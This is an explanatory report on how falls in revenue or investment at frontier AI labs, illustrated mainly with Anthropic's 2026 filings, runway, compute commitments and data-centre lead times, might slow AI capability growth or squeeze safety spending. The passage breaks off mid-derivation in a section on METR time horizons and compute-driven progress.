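# Would a fall in AI lab revenue or investment slow AI progress or leave safety work underfunded?

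## How frontier AI labs pay for research

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and SpaceX also run labs. Training one of these models uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and researchers run many smaller experiments before starting a large training run. The labs also pay for safety work, meaning research, testing and staff intended to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm.

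A funding shock is an unexpected fall in a lab's revenue, its revenue growth, or what investors will provide. It could slow capability progress, the rate at which the best AI models become able to do harder or longer tasks. Some people who worry about the risks of AI would welcome that, because it would leave more time to prepare. But the shock could also shrink the budget for safety work. Which effect is larger depends partly on where a lab's money comes from, what the lab buys with it and how much it has saved.

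### Sales, investors and parent companies

Labs earn money by selling access to their models. Businesses mostly pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word, while individuals mostly pay for monthly subscriptions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges $20 a month for its basic paid plan. For Sonnet 5.5, one of its cheaper models, it charges $2 per million tokens that a customer sends in and $10 per million that the model writes, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the market research firm Sacra. Usage fees, which stop as soon as a customer stops using the product, made up about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

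AI labs and the press often quote annualised revenue, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. This can differ from the revenue a lab records in any actual year. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was $80 billion at the end of October 2026, while Anthropic recorded $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of that year.

Outside investors are the second source of money. Most of them buy shares, which give them part of the company but no right to ask for their money back. Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round in 2021, $13 billion in September 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026. In May 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced another $65 billion, at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors can also lend, and labs have often used convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can later swap for shares.

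Some of the largest investors are also the labs' suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in Anthropic and rent computing power to it. They also buy its models and compete with it (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through online marketplaces that these three companies run. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with Microsoft. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and close to half of those costs went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by capefearadvisors. So part of what a supplier invests comes back to it as rent, and a lab that falls out with one of these companies could lose an investor, a supplier and a sales channel at once.

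The third source is a parent company's profits. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and Meta owns its own lab, and both companies make most of their money from advertising. Independent labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI have to cover the gap between their costs and sales by repeatedly persuading outsiders that the company will be worth more later. Google DeepMind has no share price or bank balance separate from Alphabet's, so it has to persuade Alphabet's management instead. Google also trains and runs its models in its own data centres on chips it designs itself, so it depends less on rivals for computing power.

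Independent labs and those owned by a larger company are therefore vulnerable to different things. If customers became less willing to pay for AI, Anthropic would lose revenue at once, while Alphabet could keep funding DeepMind from search advertising for as long as its managers and shareholders tolerated it. If advertising revenue collapsed, DeepMind might face cuts even while its models sold well. But Google owns part of Anthropic and earns money by renting data centres to it, so trouble at Anthropic would also cost Alphabet money.

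### Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026

Anthropic is the most useful example because it recently had to publish its accounts. Before a company can sell shares to the American public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO), it must file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, 2026.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, according to Kahn, which left about $13.9 billion for everything else. Research was the largest of these other expenses.

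Research compute is the computing power a lab uses to train models and run experiments. Inference compute runs finished models for customers and staff. The same chips can do both kinds of work. A lab needs inference compute in proportion to how much people use its products, but it chooses how much research compute to buy based on how fast it wants to improve its models and what it can afford.

Press reports give two figures for Anthropic's computing costs in these six months, $8.9 billion and $9.7 billion, which measure different things. The smaller figure is the company's total expense for computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this expense went to research and development and less than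 a third to serving customers.

The larger number comes from Kahn, who describes $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure costs for research and development. That description can't be right, because $9.7 billion is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing. The figure is most likely Anthropic's whole research and development expense, including researchers' pay and other costs. That reading makes the numbers reasonably consistent, with somewhat under $3 billion of computing for serving customers, around $6 billion of computing for research, and the other $3 billion or so of the research budget going mostly to staff. Either way, Anthropic used at least twice as much computing power to make new models as to run the ones it sells.

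After all operating costs, Anthropic lost $693 million in the half-year, compared with $2.1 billion a year earlier. The loss overstates how much cash the company used, because some expenses, such as paying staff partly in shares, required no cash. Nolan reported that the company made a profit of $1.6 billion excluding share-based pay and non-cash charitable donations. Its operations brought in a net $3.9 billion in cash, after using a net $1.5 billion a year earlier.

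### Why the accounts show an $80.7 billion loss

The same filing reports a net loss of $80.7 billion, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Almost all of the loss comes from convertible notes and similar contracts that Anthropic sold to investors.

An investor might lend a company $100 million with the right to swap the loan for ten million shares. When the shares are worth $10 each, that right adds little to the loan's value. If the share price rises to $30, the investor holds a claim on shares worth $300 million. Accounting rules require the company to record the debt at its current value, so it adds $200 million to the debt and books the increase as an expense, even though it has paid nothing. When the investor swaps the loan for shares, the debt disappears from the accounts.

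Anthropic's valuation rose very quickly in early 2026, and the revaluation added $72.4 billion to its expenses. Blake (2026), in *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*, attributes the remaining $8.3 billion of the $80.7 billion loss to computing, staff and research. But those costs are already included in the operating loss, which was only $0.7 billion, so about $7.6 billion must come from items outside the company's operations. OpenAI's 2025 net loss of $60.4 billion was also much larger than its operating loss of $20.9 billion.

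Operating cash flow and cash in hand are much better guides than net loss to whether a lab is running out of money. Net loss is close to useless for this purpose and can even be misleading. Under these accounting rules, a collapse in Anthropic's valuation in early 2026 would have appeared in its accounts as a gain.

### Reserves, runway and the November share sale

At the end of June, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash, out of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the money on hand at $131 billion, which probably includes short-term investments as well as cash. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic "has spent very little money", and the company has indeed used far less than investors have given it.

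By the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, according to Sacra, for a total of about $132 billion. Sacra's total of $146.6 billion also counts credit that banks have promised but Anthropic has not drawn. Such credit is worth less than cash in a crisis because lenders usually attach conditions to it.

In November 2026, Anthropic's initial public offering raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) described as a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes a planned sale of 825 million shares. About 801 million were new shares from Anthropic, and 24 million belonged to existing shareholders, who keep the proceeds from theirs. If the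 $81.3 billion counts every share and the final sale kept those proportions, Anthropic received about $79 billion before bankers' fees. Adding that to the September figure gives reserves of roughly $211 billion.

How long would this last? The usual measure is runway, which is how long a company can operate before its cash is gone:

runway = cash ÷ (yearly spending − yearly income)

A company that takes in more cash than it spends has no runway to calculate, because it isn't using up its reserves. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion more than they used in the first nine months of 2026, but that figure leaves out spending on equipment and buildings. Anthropic also told investors that it expects its costs to increase and its losses to continue, so it could still use up its reserves.

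In the third quarter Anthropic's operating costs were about $17.5 billion, or $70 billion a year. If its revenue disappeared and it cut no costs, its runway would be $211 billion ÷ $70 billion, or about three years. The runway would also be about three years if Anthropic kept all its customers and revenue stayed at the third quarter's rate of $68 billion a year, but costs doubled to $140 billion, leaving a yearly gap of $72 billion. (Both estimates treat every cost as cash, which makes the runway look a little too short.) A lab that plans for very fast growth can therefore get into financial trouble even if it keeps all its customers. This second case is far more plausible, because Anthropic has already signed contracts for much more computing power than it uses today.

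Anthropic is also in an unusually comfortable financial position. OpenAI's costs, by contrast, exceeded its revenue by $20.9 billion in 2025. A lab with that annual shortfall and $60 billion in cash would run out of money in just under three years, even if its revenue and costs stayed the same.

### Four events that affect a lab's cash differently

In news reports, an "AI downturn" can mean falling revenue, slower revenue growth, a halt in new investment, or falling share prices. These tend to happen together, but they affect a lab's cash in different ways and at different times.

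A lab loses cash fastest when its revenue falls. Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, so the loss could show up in the next month's bills. Five customers provide about a quarter of revenue, so a decision by any one of them could matter. Anthropic spends less on serving requests when customers leave, but serving them cost only about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026. Each lost dollar of revenue therefore removes at least 85 cents that would have paid for research, salaries and other expenses. If revenue in those six months had been 10% lower, Anthropic would have had about $1.4 billion less to spend. That would pay for a lot of research, but it is less than 1% of the reserves Anthropic holds after the share sale.

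When a lab's revenue grows more slowly than expected, the lab still receives more money than before, but it has planned its spending around a higher figure. It runs short when the bills for that spending fall due, which may be months or years after the sales forecast turned out wrong.

Slower revenue growth began to narrow the margin that pays for Anthropic's research in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second but by 47% from the second to the third, when it reached $17.0 billion. These figures contradict Blake's claim that the growth rate held up over the summer. Computing costs rose from $5.6 billion in the second quarter to $9.9 billion in the third, partly because the company rented expensive capacity at short notice. Revenue per dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Operations still brought in cash, so the company did not have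 to draw on its reserves to fund them.

When investors stop funding a lab, it keeps the money they have already put in, because shareholders can't return their shares to the company for a refund. Lenders, however, can decline to renew a loan. The lab loses its next round of funding, and how soon that hurts depends on how long its cash will last. With reserves of $211 billion, Anthropic could get through a year in which nobody wanted to invest in AI. A lab that spends twice what it earns and has six months of cash would have to start cutting spending almost immediately, and probably earlier than the arithmetic suggests, because its managers would expect the cash to run out.

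A fall in a lab's share price doesn't directly reduce the lab's cash. When one investor sells Anthropic shares to another at a lower price, the money passes between the two investors. The price fall isn't a funding shock by the definition above, but it can lead to one. The lab would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same amount in its next share sale, and staff paid partly in shares may ask for more cash or leave.

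AI labs can still raise large sums when the share prices of related companies fall. In October 2026, shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, three companies that rent out computing power for AI, fell more than 30% as investors compared the industry's spending with its revenue, according to a Reuters report that EconoTimes cited. Anthropic completed its record share sale the following month.

### Investment as a cause and as a signal

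If investment in AI fell sharply and models improved more slowly over the next two years than before, the loss of money might have slowed the research. But investors might also have cut back because they expected progress to slow.

Investment in AI labs could fall because interest rates rise and large funds move their money into bonds, even while models are improving as fast as ever and the labs have good uses for the cash. The labs would then buy less research compute, hire fewer people and try fewer ideas, and progress would slow. Because the fall in investment would be a cause of the slowdown, much of the lost speed should return if the money did.

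In the other version, a new generation of models costs several times as much to train as the last and is barely better. Investors decide that future sales will disappoint, and they stop investing. The fall in investment is then a sign of a slowdown that had already begun for technical reasons. Restoring the investment would pay for another expensive generation with the same poor results. The two versions can also happen in sequence, when a technical disappointment drives investors away and the lack of money then makes recovery harder.

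If investors tend to leave when a technology stalls, a simple comparison of investment and progress in past downturns will make money look more important than it is. Checking which fell first helps only partly to show whether funding cuts caused a slowdown or resulted from one. Investors try to look ahead, and some hear about disappointing results before the public does, so investment can fall in response to a slowdown that isn't yet visible. Better evidence comes from shocks unrelated to the technology, such as a banking crisis or a change in tax law.

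A funding shock that hits one lab and spares the others (a single-firm shock, as opposed to a common shock that hits them all) can be a sign that the field is moving quickly. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower revenue growth in the third quarter mainly to the quality of its models relative to the competition. Users disliked several versions of its Opus model, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the summer. Anthropic's price cuts contributed too. The company estimated that they lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's growth slowed partly because a rival's models had improved.

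## How a funding shortfall reaches the research budget

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on computing rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for donations. Anthropic had large reserves, so it had little reason to cut research.

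### Reserves and borrowing

When a lab receives less money than it expected in a month, it usually draws on its reserves to pay salaries and rent. Managers have little reason to stop a project over one bad month, since customers may come back and restarting research is slow.

Anthropic's reserves are larger than the first reports of its share sale implied. Those reports gave a figure of $81.3 billion for 980 million shares. When the sale closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had also exercised an option on another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion at $83 a share. A private sale of shares to selected investors closed at the same time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gave its planned size as $26 billion. If the private sale reached that size, Anthropic now holds about $250 billion before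 fees, rather than the $211 billion suggested by the earlier figure.

Now that Anthropic is a public company, pressure from shareholders may lead its managers to cut spending sooner, well before cash runs low. Phillips (2026), in *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part*, expects shareholders to watch whether the company can stop relying on constant capital from investors and suppliers.

A lab that wants to protect its reserves can seek outside funding. Google DeepMind would ask Alphabet. An independent lab would try to borrow, and its suppliers may be willing to lend because they want its orders. Broadcom, which leases systems built around Google's chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued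 during what the contract calls a breach period. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. Over five years, $1 billion of deferred rent would grow to about $1.56 billion at 9%, or about $1.9 billion at 13%.

Other funding from suppliers could stop just as sales fall. Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion more through December 2030, but it can defer funding that depends on Anthropic meeting revenue targets over the previous twelve months (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Amazon has offered another $15 billion, in $5 billion instalments that depend on how much computing capacity Anthropic takes up.

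### How much Anthropic has promised to pay

Reserves and loans give a lab time to reduce its spending, but it can't cut costs it is already obliged to pay. Under a compute commitment, a lab agrees to buy or lease computing power for years ahead, and it often has to pay even if it doesn't use the capacity.

In its amended prospectus of November 10, 2026, Anthropic listed $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. EconoTimes reported that $451.6 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, including about $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, and that the rest is due by 2045. The payments average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion, so it will need much more revenue or a large part of its reserves to make these payments.

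Earlier reports gave much lower totals, mostly because they left things out:

- Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud computing purchases. Adding leases on chips raised the total to as much as $750 billion.
- KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* relied on a confidential draft and counted six partners. Some of those deals have grown since. The one with SpaceX's AI division went from $84.5 billion to $120.5 billion.
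- Forlini reported $542 billion to $567 billion. That is $417 billion of commitments plus $125 billion to $150 billion for capacity arriving between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic leaves the later capacity out of its table of obligations because the cost depends on deliveries and prices.
- The amendment of November 2 gave $895.4 billion for all purchases and leases, including those signed after September. The November 10 figure updates it.

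Anthropic must pay roughly half of the $900.9 billion regardless of use. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts its minimum payments to three cloud companies at $276.2 billion. Google is due $121.3 billion of this, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft the remaining $44.9 billion. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can leave these contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach, although it can also cancel Microsoft capacity that is never delivered. The Broadcom leases, which KSL put at $161.2 billion, are also largely non-cancellable. The cloud minimums and the leases total about $437 billion, close to the $441.7 billion that AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classes as non-cancellable.

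The later commitments are less firm. About $213.8 billion depends on conditions, such as a supplier getting financing, or comes with a right to cancel. But *Anthropic, Amended*, in the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), points out that only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027. So cancelling these deals would do little to help a lab that ran short of cash next spring.

### Why customers can leave sooner

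Anthropic's customers have promised it very little by comparison. Kahn reports that at the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to record, which is around 15% of what it owes suppliers in the coming year. Customers who pay by the token can switch to another company's model at any time, but suppliers have to find land, power and chips before they earn anything, and their lenders want assurance of years of payment. Anthropic has been offering customers cheaper tokens in return for multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which would narrow the gap between what it has promised suppliers and what customers have promised it.

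Fixed computing costs take up a smaller share of revenue as sales grow and a larger share as sales fall. Anthropic's computing costs were about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of capacity it had already ordered. If revenue then fell by 30% and the computing bill stayed the same, that share would rise to 79%.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a conference in December 2025 that a lab loses customers to competitors if it orders too little capacity and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on the quality of the forecasts, and demand for AI has been very hard to predict.

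Anthropic's large contract with SpaceX is much easier to leave. It will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either company can give 90 days' notice starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March for the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop this capacity first. That would quickly save a lot of money, but Anthropic would also lose a lot of computing power. By comparison, its entire computing bill in the third quarter was about $3.3 billion a month.

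Anthropic may have less of this flexibility later. Short-term capacity made up about half of its third-quarter computing bill, and the company plans to replace it with cheaper long-term contracts. These contracts will lower its costs in a good year, but they will also leave it with less capacity that it can cancel if funding falls.

### A 25% shortfall that halves flexible spending

A hypothetical lab has $60 billion in cash and spends $80 billion a year, $50 billion of it under contracts it can't cancel. It expected $60 billion a year in revenue, which would have left a gap of $20 billion a year and enough cash to cover it for three years. But revenue comes in at $45 billion, 25% below plan.

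| $ billion a year | Plan | After the shortfall | After cuts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Revenue | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| Committed spending | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Flexible spending | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Gap paid from cash | 20 | 35 | 20 |
| Runway, in years | 3.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

To restore the three-year runway, the lab has to save $15 billion a year, all of it from the $30 billion it is free to change. So a 25% shortfall in revenue halves its flexible spending. If it had no commitments, it could save the same amount by cutting its whole budget by 19%. The general formula is:

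share of flexible spending cut = revenue shortfall ÷ (total spending − committed spending)

The lab can delay this cut because it has cash, and its managers may expect sales to recover. If they wait a year and sales don't recover, cash falls to $25 billion. For that to last three years, the gap can be only $8.3 billion a year, so the lab has to cut $26.7 billion, or 89% of its flexible spending. If its commitments had meanwhile risen from $50 billion to $55 billion, cancelling all its flexible spending still wouldn't make the cash last three years.

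A lab short of money would probably freeze hiring first, because that is quick to do and easy to reverse. It could then let short-term computing contracts lapse, drop orders that aren't yet binding and stop the projects furthest from making money. Redundancies save relatively little at a company that spends much more on computing than on staff. A lab with large binding commitments to buy computing could therefore end up with plenty of computing power and too few people to use it well.

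### Using idle inference compute for research

When customers leave, they stop using chips that the lab still has to pay for. The lab can run experiments on those chips instead, so its research compute might rise for a while after its revenue falls.

Losing customers would free only a modest amount of extra computing power for research at Anthropic, because it already uses most of its computing power for research. Based on its figures for the first half of 2026, losing a quarter of customer use would free at most $0.6 billion of computing, adding about 9% to the roughly $6.5 billion not used to serve customers. Losing all customer use would add 37%.

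Some of the freed capacity would go to other customers. The technology analyst Nick Patience cites a November survey in which 62% of companies using Claude said usage limits had recently slowed or blocked their work. If Anthropic could serve them better, it would win back some of the lost revenue but have less capacity left for research.

The gain in research compute also depends on why revenue fell. If a lab cuts its prices, it earns less, but its customers use as many chips as before, or more, so the cut frees no inference compute for research. A loss of investment doesn't free any either.

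Labs also face technical limits in moving chips from serving customers to training. A large training run needs many similar chips with very fast connections, because the chips constantly exchange results. Chips that serve customers may be spread over several sites and come from different makers. Forlini notes that Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, with its own software assigning work among them. A lab can't simply combine all these chips into one larger training cluster. Scattered chips are better suited to small experiments, testing, and training methods in which a model makes many separate attempts at a problem and learns from the graded results.

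Redirecting the chips to research doesn't save the lab any cash, since it still pays the same rent with less revenue. A lab short of cash would want to cancel the capacity or find another buyer for it, so any rise in research compute would probably last only until the lab could do so. For Anthropic's SpaceX capacity, that might be a few months.

### How long it takes to add computing power

Cuts to future capacity take longer to show up, because data centres already under construction keep opening. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, argues that construction times will slow the growth of computing power even without a funding shock. Investors don't know what a thousandfold expansion would earn, so they will probably pay for a smaller one first, see how much money the resulting models make and then decide whether to continue.

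Epoch AI concludes that every tenfold increase in computing adds roughly a year to a project's lead time, the period between planning it and deploying the result. Renting less than $30 million of chips involves almost no delay, while buying up to $1 billion of them takes about six months. A data centre costing around $3 billion takes one to two years, and a very large one costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three. A project of around $300 billion requires chip makers to build new factories, which takes four to five years.

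It applies this to OpenAI, which it estimates had more than $15 billion worth of computing power, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this to around 2035. Training runs could keep growing quickly for another year or two if labs gave them a larger share of their computing power.

The institute admits that the delay could be about half as long. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Anthropic's contracts also only partly fit the argument. The company has signed for capacity as far ahead as 2045, before anyone could know what the first few years would earn. But many of the later commitments are conditional, and Amazon releases its money in instalments, so both sides can still stop at some points.

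A funding shock interrupts this process when investors decide whether to fund the next step. If they refuse to pay for a large data centre in 2027, the lab has less computing power from 2029 or 2030, when the centre would have opened. If they change their minds in 2028, the lab still has to wait two or three years for a replacement. A brief fall in investment can therefore cause a shortage of computing power that starts years later and continues after investment recovers.

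Labs can also lose future computing capacity when their suppliers run out of money. Patience reported in November that Anthropic could end a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, which had missed a deadline for leasing a site, and that up to $44.6 billion of capacity from Nscale still lacked financing. CoreWeave's unsecured bonds were yielding around 15%, which suggests that lenders see a serious risk of default. Even with $250 billion in reserves, Anthropic might not get the computing power it ordered.

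### How much computing revenue can support

A rough calculation shows how much computing power a lab can afford from sales. The industry usually measures data centres by their power use. A 1-gigawatt campus, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $40 billion to $50 billion to build and fill with chips. Renting it on a long contract costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. A lab with $100 billion in annual revenue could rent about 5 gigawatts for $50 billion to $75 billion a year and have $25 billion to $50 billion left for staff and other costs.

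A lab with $100 billion in revenue could afford about 5 gigawatts of computing capacity in total. Anthropic's annualised revenue was already $80 billion in October 2026. If training kept growing at its recent rate, a single training system would need about 5 gigawatts in 2028, leaving nothing for customers or smaller experiments. The lab would therefore have to slow down even if its sales met expectations. A 25% revenue shortfall would reduce the capacity it could afford to less than 4 gigawatts.

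Investors can fund a lab's spending above this limit for some years, and Alphabet and Meta can use profits from their other businesses. But if labs spend far more than the limit because models are improving, they will probably need to borrow much more. A fall in funding would then do more damage than it would now.

### Who keeps the data centres after a default

A lab that stops paying for computing power loses access to it, but the chips still exist. Google, Amazon and Microsoft own or control most of the data centres they rent to Anthropic. They could use the capacity for their own models or rent it to someone else.

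Ownership is more complicated when a lab leases chips directly. The news site Forkast describes $71 billion of debt raised through companies created to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, these companies would still own the chips, and their lenders would rely on the chips for repayment. For about $30 billion of the debt, Broadcom has promised to cover part of any loss in the chips' value.

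If a shock hit only one lab and that lab failed, rivals would probably take over much of its capacity, and the field might lose little research compute. Google could even end up with more computing power for DeepMind. If a shock hit the whole industry, chip owners would have more chips than customers wanted to rent at the old price.

Rents could then fall very far, because the owners have already paid for the chips. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a 1-gigawatt campus uses about $0.5 billion of electricity a year, a small fraction of the $10 billion to $15 billion in rent that its builder was counting on. Even with the cost of staff and repairs, an owner would lose less by renting the chips out cheaply than by switching them off.

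A lab with cash and few spending commitments would benefit most from a glut of computing capacity. University researchers and small companies could afford experiments that had been too expensive. Anthropic would still owe much of its existing bill, since its minimum payments to Google run until 2033. Low prices would also discourage companies from building more data centres. As old chips wore out or became obsolete and demand recovered, the glut could turn into a shortage.

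### A timeline for a shock in January 2027

Suppose every frontier lab loses a quarter of its revenue in January 2027 and investors become much more cautious. For Anthropic, at its third-quarter level of sales, that would be about $1.4 billion a month. The contract dates and construction times above suggest roughly this sequence:

| Date | Likely effects |
|---|---|
| January to March 2027 | Revenue falls and reserves cover the difference. Some inference compute becomes available for research. Anthropic can give notice on its SpaceX agreements. |
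| April to June 2027 | SpaceX capacity ends if Anthropic gave notice, saving up to $3.1 billion a month. Labs with less cash freeze hiring and stop some projects. |
| July to December 2027 | Google can defer funding if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months misses its targets. Rents fall on capacity that has no long-term customer. Conditional orders start to lapse. |
| 2028 to 2030 | Data centres that investors declined to fund in 2027 don't open. Research compute falls below the level labs had planned. |
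| 2031 to 2032 | The chip factories that companies cancelled in 2027 would have started production around now, so chips may be scarcer if demand has recovered. |
| 2033 to 2036 | Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Microsoft end in 2033, and those to Amazon in 2036. |

The invented lab would have much less time. Without cuts, it would run out of cash around September 2028. It would have to reduce its flexible spending during 2027, before most of the missing data centres were due to open.

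## What slower growth in computing power does to AI capability

When a lab buys fewer chips, it keeps the ones it has, so its computing power usually continues to grow, but more slowly. The effect on AI progress depends on how much that growth slows and how closely progress follows it.

### What happens when purchases halve

Suppose a lab owns 100 units of computing power and plans to buy 200 more this year, which would triple its stock. If a funding shock halves its purchases, the stock only doubles. This kind of growth is easiest to compare in logarithms, which give every doubling the same weight. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10 and that of 2 is 0.69, so by this measure halving purchases cuts the first year's growth by 37%.

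The lab falls further behind if it can't raise its purchases again. The table shows the stock at the end of each year, with that year's logarithmic growth in brackets. The figures don't account for wear or the falling price of chips.

| Year | Purchases triple every year, as planned | Purchases stay at 200 | Purchases halve and stay at 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 300 (1.10) | 300 (1.10) | 200 (0.69) |
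| 2 | 900 (1.10) | 500 (0.51) | 300 (0.41) |
| 3 | 2,700 (1.10) | 700 (0.34) | 400 (0.29) |

A lab has to buy more computing power each year to keep its total growing at the same rate. If it buys 200 units in the first year and 200 again in the second, its computing power grows less than half as fast in the second year as it planned. So growth in a lab's computing power can slow sharply even if its revenue only stops growing.

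A short shock does much less damage. If purchases halved in the first year but then tripled every year from that lower level, the lab's stock of computing power would settle at about half the planned level, leaving the lab seven or eight months behind.

Chips wearing out would make growth slower than the table shows, and cheaper chips would make it faster. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a lab with a flat budget could still buy somewhat more computing power every year. The tripling in the example is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

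But OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). A lab that rents chips pays every year for all the chips it uses. If rents don't change, a flat bill keeps its computing power flat, and halving the bill cuts its computing power by about half. The example therefore fits Google, or the industry as a whole, better than Anthropic. Anthropic's long contracts make a sudden halving unlikely.

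A lab that rents computing power can also take capacity from other users. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest labs together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15%. If a slump hit smaller AI companies hardest, the leading labs could keep growing even while the industry built fewer data centres, but only for a few years. For example, if two labs started with a combined 20% of the world's computing power and quadrupled their own every year while the world's total tripled, they would use about 80% of it within five years.

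After that, the leading labs could increase their computing power only about as fast as the industry built more. To keep the labs' computing power growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. So the growth in computing power will probably slow within a few years even without a funding shock. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also lists a failure to earn enough from AI as a possible limit on progress.

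### How METR measures capability

Estimating the effect on progress requires a measure of capability that can be compared over many years. The most widely used one is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how to measure a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on each of over a hundred tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because models succeed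 more reliably on shorter tasks.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and a model may finish a two-hour task in much less than two hours. The people METR pays to do the tasks have little background in each one, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of a new hire's work than to two hours of an experienced employee's.

### Why progress might be proportional to compute growth

From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew roughly 3.3-fold a year. Computing power grew at a steady rate over the same years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses these trends to forecast the time horizon if computing power grows more slowly.

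They begin with effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If researchers find a method that gets the same result from half the computing power, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The time horizon depends on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the methods, and F is some function that turns effective compute into a time horizon.

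Next they need to explain why A rises, in other words what produces algorithmic progress. They use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is how fast methods improve, and E is the computing power researchers use for experiments. A higher λ means additional experiments help more. A higher β means the difficulty of finding good ideas rises faster as methods improve.

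Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. In the long run, therefore:

growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

This strong claim implies that if a lab stopped adding computing power for experiments, its algorithmic progress would gradually fall towards zero, because the same number of experiments would produce fewer and fewer improvements.

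The last step connects effective compute to the time horizon. Let γ be the percentage increase in the time horizon when effective compute rises by 1%. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the rate g, then:

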